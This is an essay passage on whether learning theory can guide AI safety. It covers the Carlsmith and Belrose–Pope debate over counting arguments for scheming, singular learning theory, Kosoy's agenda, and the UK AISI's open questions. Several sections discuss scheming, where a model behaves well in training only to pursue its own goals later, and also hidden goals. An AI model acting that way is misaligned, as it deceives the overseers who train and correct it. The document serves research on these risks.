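Suppose someone thinks early theories guide their technology either 70% or 20% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The chance that the next early theory will help is then 45%. If learning theory is a randomly chosen case and it failed, that chance falls to about 34%. But if a critic searched through many technologies until a failure turned up, the chance should stay at 45%, because the critic would have found a failure at either rate. The fall to 34% also treats learning theory as a complete failure, which is an exaggeration because the theory produced boosting.

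Critics chose this case partly because theory did badly in it, but also because safety researchers now have to deal with deep networks, which makes it more relevant than the history of bridges or steam engines. Supporters of early theory also choose favorable precedents. Shannon's search trees came before strong chess programs and guided their design, and the theory of computability that Valiant took as his model came before electronic computers.

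Both sides have used aviation as an example. In an online discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader argued that safety and capability have to develop together. Another pointed out that people who knew the basic physics of bridges and aircraft still needed practical experiments. A co-author of the agenda agreed, but replied that nobody should build a large airliner before understanding the relevant physics. He or she also thought that the AI systems of the time were too far from general intelligence for safety work on them to be of much use later, and doubted that deeper neural networks would be enough to get there. But researchers had already found adversarial examples in the networks of the time, and more than ten years later they were still studying the same weakness in far larger ones.

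*Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*, a post by a researcher who had spent two years on the subject, draws an analogy with physics. Someone in the 1920s who worried about weapons based on the energy of the stars would have been proved right within about 25 years, but could have made little progress on nuclear safety before physicists developed quantum mechanics. The analogy is an argument against working directly on a solution, but not against preparing, since the same person could have studied physics and been ready when the time came.

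### Studying deep learning instead

Both the 1920s example and the agenda raise the question of how much to assume about future systems. A theorist who assumes more can prove or measure more, but runs a greater risk that the real systems will be different. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues that agent foundations assumes too little. Much of the early work supposed only that a future AI would choose the actions with the best expected results according to some goal. Assuming that future systems will closely resemble the language models of 2023 would be too much. The post proposes the intermediate assumption that they will be neural networks, and recommends looking for general regularities in how such networks learn.

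Findings of this kind could be relevant to some people's fear that an AI might suddenly acquire a simple core of general intelligence late in training and lose its good behaviour in the process. If Michaud and colleagues are right that networks learn the most useful skills first, such a core should appear early, because it would be useful and quick to learn. The post presents this as a hypothesis, which researchers can test on existing networks. It also argues that a theory of agents in general is of little help with the question of whether training will give a network the goals its developers intended, because that problem arises only when an AI is built by training.

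*Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* reached a similar conclusion while expressing doubt that current methods would lead to general intelligence. It argued that working on today's networks would at least develop tools and intuition. Some of these do transfer. For example, researchers who had learned to interpret image networks reused their strategies on language models.

One reader of the deep-learning proposal thought that supporters of agent foundations would still object that a safe neural network might design a successor that works in some other way, such as a hand-written search program. Human values would have to be preserved in the successor too, but a theory of neural networks would not cover it. A theory that covered every possible successor would have to assume almost nothing about how the systems work, and according to the proposal, this is why agent foundations has progressed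 slowly.

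## 2023–2026: Learning theory applied to alignment questions

Safety researchers have also used the failure of the old bounds as evidence about a danger they call scheming. A scheming AI would behave well in training only because this helps it gain power later, for its own purposes. *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, examines the reasons for expecting such systems, including a counting argument. A model that scores well in training because it wants what its developers want must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well in training is useful for nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, so training should, other things equal, produce a schemer.

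### Counting goals and counting functions

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on the blog AI Optimists. They built a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false:

1. To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can give any answer at all on unseen inputs.
3. There are therefore more networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
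4. Training should, other things equal, produce a network that overfits.

Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit all 992 examples. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalise to new problems.

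Networks generalise even though bad solutions exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such solutions by rewarding networks for failing on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. In one experiment, they lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when nobody has a reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how people divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a paradox from geometry. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random,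 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until somebody specifies the procedure, and a count of possible goals has the same problem.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate place for a goal that training could fill with almost anything. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

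Carlsmith answered that he preferred a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Anyone who doesn't know Bob's tastes should give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. If Bob went golfing last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, counting would have given the wrong answer about his leisure, but this reveals little about where he ate. To make scheming improbable, in Carlsmith's view, somebody has to name a property that training prefers and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, and schemers may not lack it, because their goals can be very simple. (He gave more weight to a consideration on the other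 side, the extra reasoning that scheming requires.)

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions, because many programs can compute the same function. If a general rule for addition takes 100 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the other 900 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs contain the rule. If storing the training examples takes 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ programs do that, whatever they answer on other inputs. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, but it might still favour schemers.

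Belrose objected that training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure and running time are fixed, and does not search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger admitted that he had no mathematical proof that deception is likely, and he expected more from experiments than from theory on this question.

The analogy with overfitting defeats any argument that treats all functions that fit the training data as equally likely, but it gives much weaker support for putting the probability of scheming at 0.1%. Held-out examples expose a network that overfits, but a schemer would answer them as well as an honest model would. Good test results are therefore less direct evidence against scheming than against overfitting.

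A program can also learn a simple but wrong rule in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the program learned to go right instead. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem. This worked because moving the coin exposed the wrong rule, but a capable schemer would pass the additional tests too. Theory would give guidance if it predicted which training set-ups produce schemers and experiments then confirmed the prediction. Neither side of the dispute offered a theory that could make such predictions.

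### Singular learning theory

Hubinger's reply raises the question of how much of the space of weights each kind of solution occupies. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has studied this for more than two decades in what he calls singular learning theory. Ordinary statistics assumes that each setting of the parameters gives a different function, and that the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. With d parameters, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum then shrinks like ε^(d/2). In neural networks many settings give the same function, and the volume shrinks like

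ε^λ

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and it can be far smaller than d/2.

The function abx, which has two parameters a and b, shows why. Suppose the correct output is always zero and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then (ab)², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero, whatever the value of the other, so the best settings form a cross. For the function a + bx, with inputs that also average zero, the loss is a² + b², which is zero only when both parameters are zero. The table gives the share of settings, with both parameters between −1 and 1, whose loss is within ε of the minimum.

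| | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + bx | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 |
| abx | 5.6% | 0.79% | ½ |

By this measure, abx is as complex as a function with one parameter, since only the product ab affects its output. A network contains many such products, because each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by some weights and its output by others. Counting parameters therefore overstates a network's complexity.

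Most of the theory concerns Bayesian inference, which gives each setting of the weights a probability instead of training a single network. After n examples, only settings within roughly 1/n of the lowest loss in their region matter much, and they occupy a volume of about n^(−λ). The most probable region is therefore the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a loss of 0.51, while a complex one has λ = 50 and a loss of 0.50. The simple solution has the lower total up to about 42,600 examples, and the complex one does after that.

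To estimate λ around a trained network, researchers let its weights drift at random near their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a broad region and a low λ. Liam Carroll and colleagues did this in 2025 with small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Training first moved towards a general method with a low estimated λ, then settled on a solution that had memorised the rules in the training data and had a higher estimated λ. This order matches the Bayesian calculation if training steps are treated as additional examples.

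Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that safety needs a theory of this kind. Developers try to align a model mostly by changing its training data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour or human ratings of its answers. The data affect the model's internal workings only indirectly, and two models with the same training results can work differently inside and so behave differently in new situations. Even if the intended behaviour is the best solution for the data, training may stop at a simpler one with a slightly higher loss. For example, a shortcut that satisfies most of thousands of pages of rules about human values may be simpler than following them all. On this account, the preference for simplicity that helps networks to generalise could also make them unsafe.

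They compare the situation to that of steam engines, which had accidents as pressures and temperatures rose and needed a deeper theory of heat to be made safe.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that ordinary training may not find the solutions that Bayesian inference makes most probable. The transformer experiment suggests that training and Bayesian inference can behave alike, but the simple solution there was the one that generalised, so the experiment did not demonstrate a dangerous shortcut. Another critic objected that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory did not yet do so. Others doubt that anyone can understand these systems deeply enough, and would rather work on safeguards around them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

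The theory would guide developers if they predicted from a measured λ that a model would misbehave on new inputs and tests then confirmed the prediction, or if they could work out from the theory which training data to change. There seems to be no clear case of either as of late 2026.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI has supported, wants a mathematical theory of agents in general, including people. She builds it from statistical and computational learning theory, so the argument from precedent applies especially strongly to her agenda. In an interview with Will Petillo, she says she starts from AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every possible program as a description of the world and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, partly because some programs never finish and no general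 method can identify them. Kosoy hopes to replace this with a "frugal universal prior", a collection of possible worlds rich enough to cover many kinds of phenomena but structured enough for efficient learning.

AIXI also assumes that the world is simpler than the agent. This assumption fails if the world contains a copy of the agent or something that can simulate it. In Newcomb's problem, a standard example, a predictor offers the agent two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent cannot simulate the predictor, because the predictor is simulating the agent.

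Kosoy's answer, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent work with an incomplete description of the world. The agent considers every probability distribution the description allows and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, it values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents. According to Kosoy, the theory gives the best behaviour in problems like Newcomb's. Like classical learning theory, infra-Bayesianism uses the worst case, but only among worlds that fit what the agent knows.

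Kosoy wants theory early because measurements on current systems may not apply to later ones. A trend can hold until behaviour suddenly changes, or developers can switch to another kind of algorithm. She says researchers who only extrapolate look one step ahead and miss "the cliff that's three steps ahead". She also favours experiments, but thinks theory is the more neglected side of alignment research. She expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, which would leave more time for the work than MIRI expected.

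Kosoy also argues that theorists can make progress without much new data, because algorithms are mathematical objects. She accepts that theorists need some facts about the world, but thinks physics and other existing sciences may supply enough. The history of learning theory gives some reason to doubt this, because theorists had the same physics and still could not describe photographs mathematically. Kosoy herself says that nobody has characterised the class of functions that networks learn in practice.

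She sees three ways for the agenda to affect real systems:

- Somebody develops a theory of deep learning, and researchers combine it with her theory of agents to draw conclusions about real networks.
- Researchers design new algorithms that they can prove safe and that replace deep learning.
- Developers copy ideas from simple algorithms with proofs into networks without them.

Replacing deep learning with provable algorithms would repeat what happened with support vector machines if those algorithms turned out to be less capable. Copying their ideas into deep learning has a better precedent in deep Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, which theorists understand well, a program learns a table of how good each action is in each situation. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The same proofs don't hold for this version, but its designers worked by analogy with the original.

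A practical learning algorithm with a proof that it stays safe under realistic assumptions would count as guidance from theory, especially if developers built on it. No such algorithm seems to exist as of late 2026.

### What funders and theorists ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a computable prior of the kind Kosoy wants among the open questions in *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question. Another open question, from singular learning theory, is whether learning coefficients measured during training can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty.

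Other questions concern errors that don't show up in an average. Some proposed training methods come with a proof that a model will be honest in all but a share ε of cases. If ε is one in 10,000, a model that makes a million decisions may be dishonest in 100 of them, and an opponent may be able to choose which. AISI therefore asks whether theorists can prove limits on what a system can do in the remaining cases. It also wants bounds that link an opponent's power to the harm a mistake could cause, which could range from a typing error in a hospital note to a hundredfold overdose. Another question is whether theorists can prove a limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers train it on something else.

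AISI complains that most explanations of such failures are stories told afterwards rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted them. A limit on forgetting, for example, would meet this standard for guidance only if it were low enough to be useful and held for models that weren't used to derive it. AISI knew of no prior work on that question either.

Mikhail Belkin, whose group named double descent, has argued that society cannot manage the risks of deep learning without a fundamental mathematical theory of it. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) summarises his case. Belkin uses "theory" to mean finding precise, measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists do, rather than proving rigorous theorems. This approach is close to the later "learning mechanics" programme. He thinks such a theory is feasible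 because deep learning's success seems to depend on fundamental patterns in data, not on lucky features of particular datasets.

Scaling laws already meet Belkin's description of a theory, but they forecast only the loss, which did not indicate how truthful or toxic Chinchilla would be. To help manage the risks that concern Belkin, theorists would need a comparable law for a quantity that tracks dangerous behaviour, and the law would have to hold for models larger than those used to fit it. AISI similarly asks for a measurable sign that a model is hiding a goal of its own, and asks whether simple scaling laws could forecast the model size at which that sign would rise sharply. It also lists this among the questions on which it knows of no prior work.
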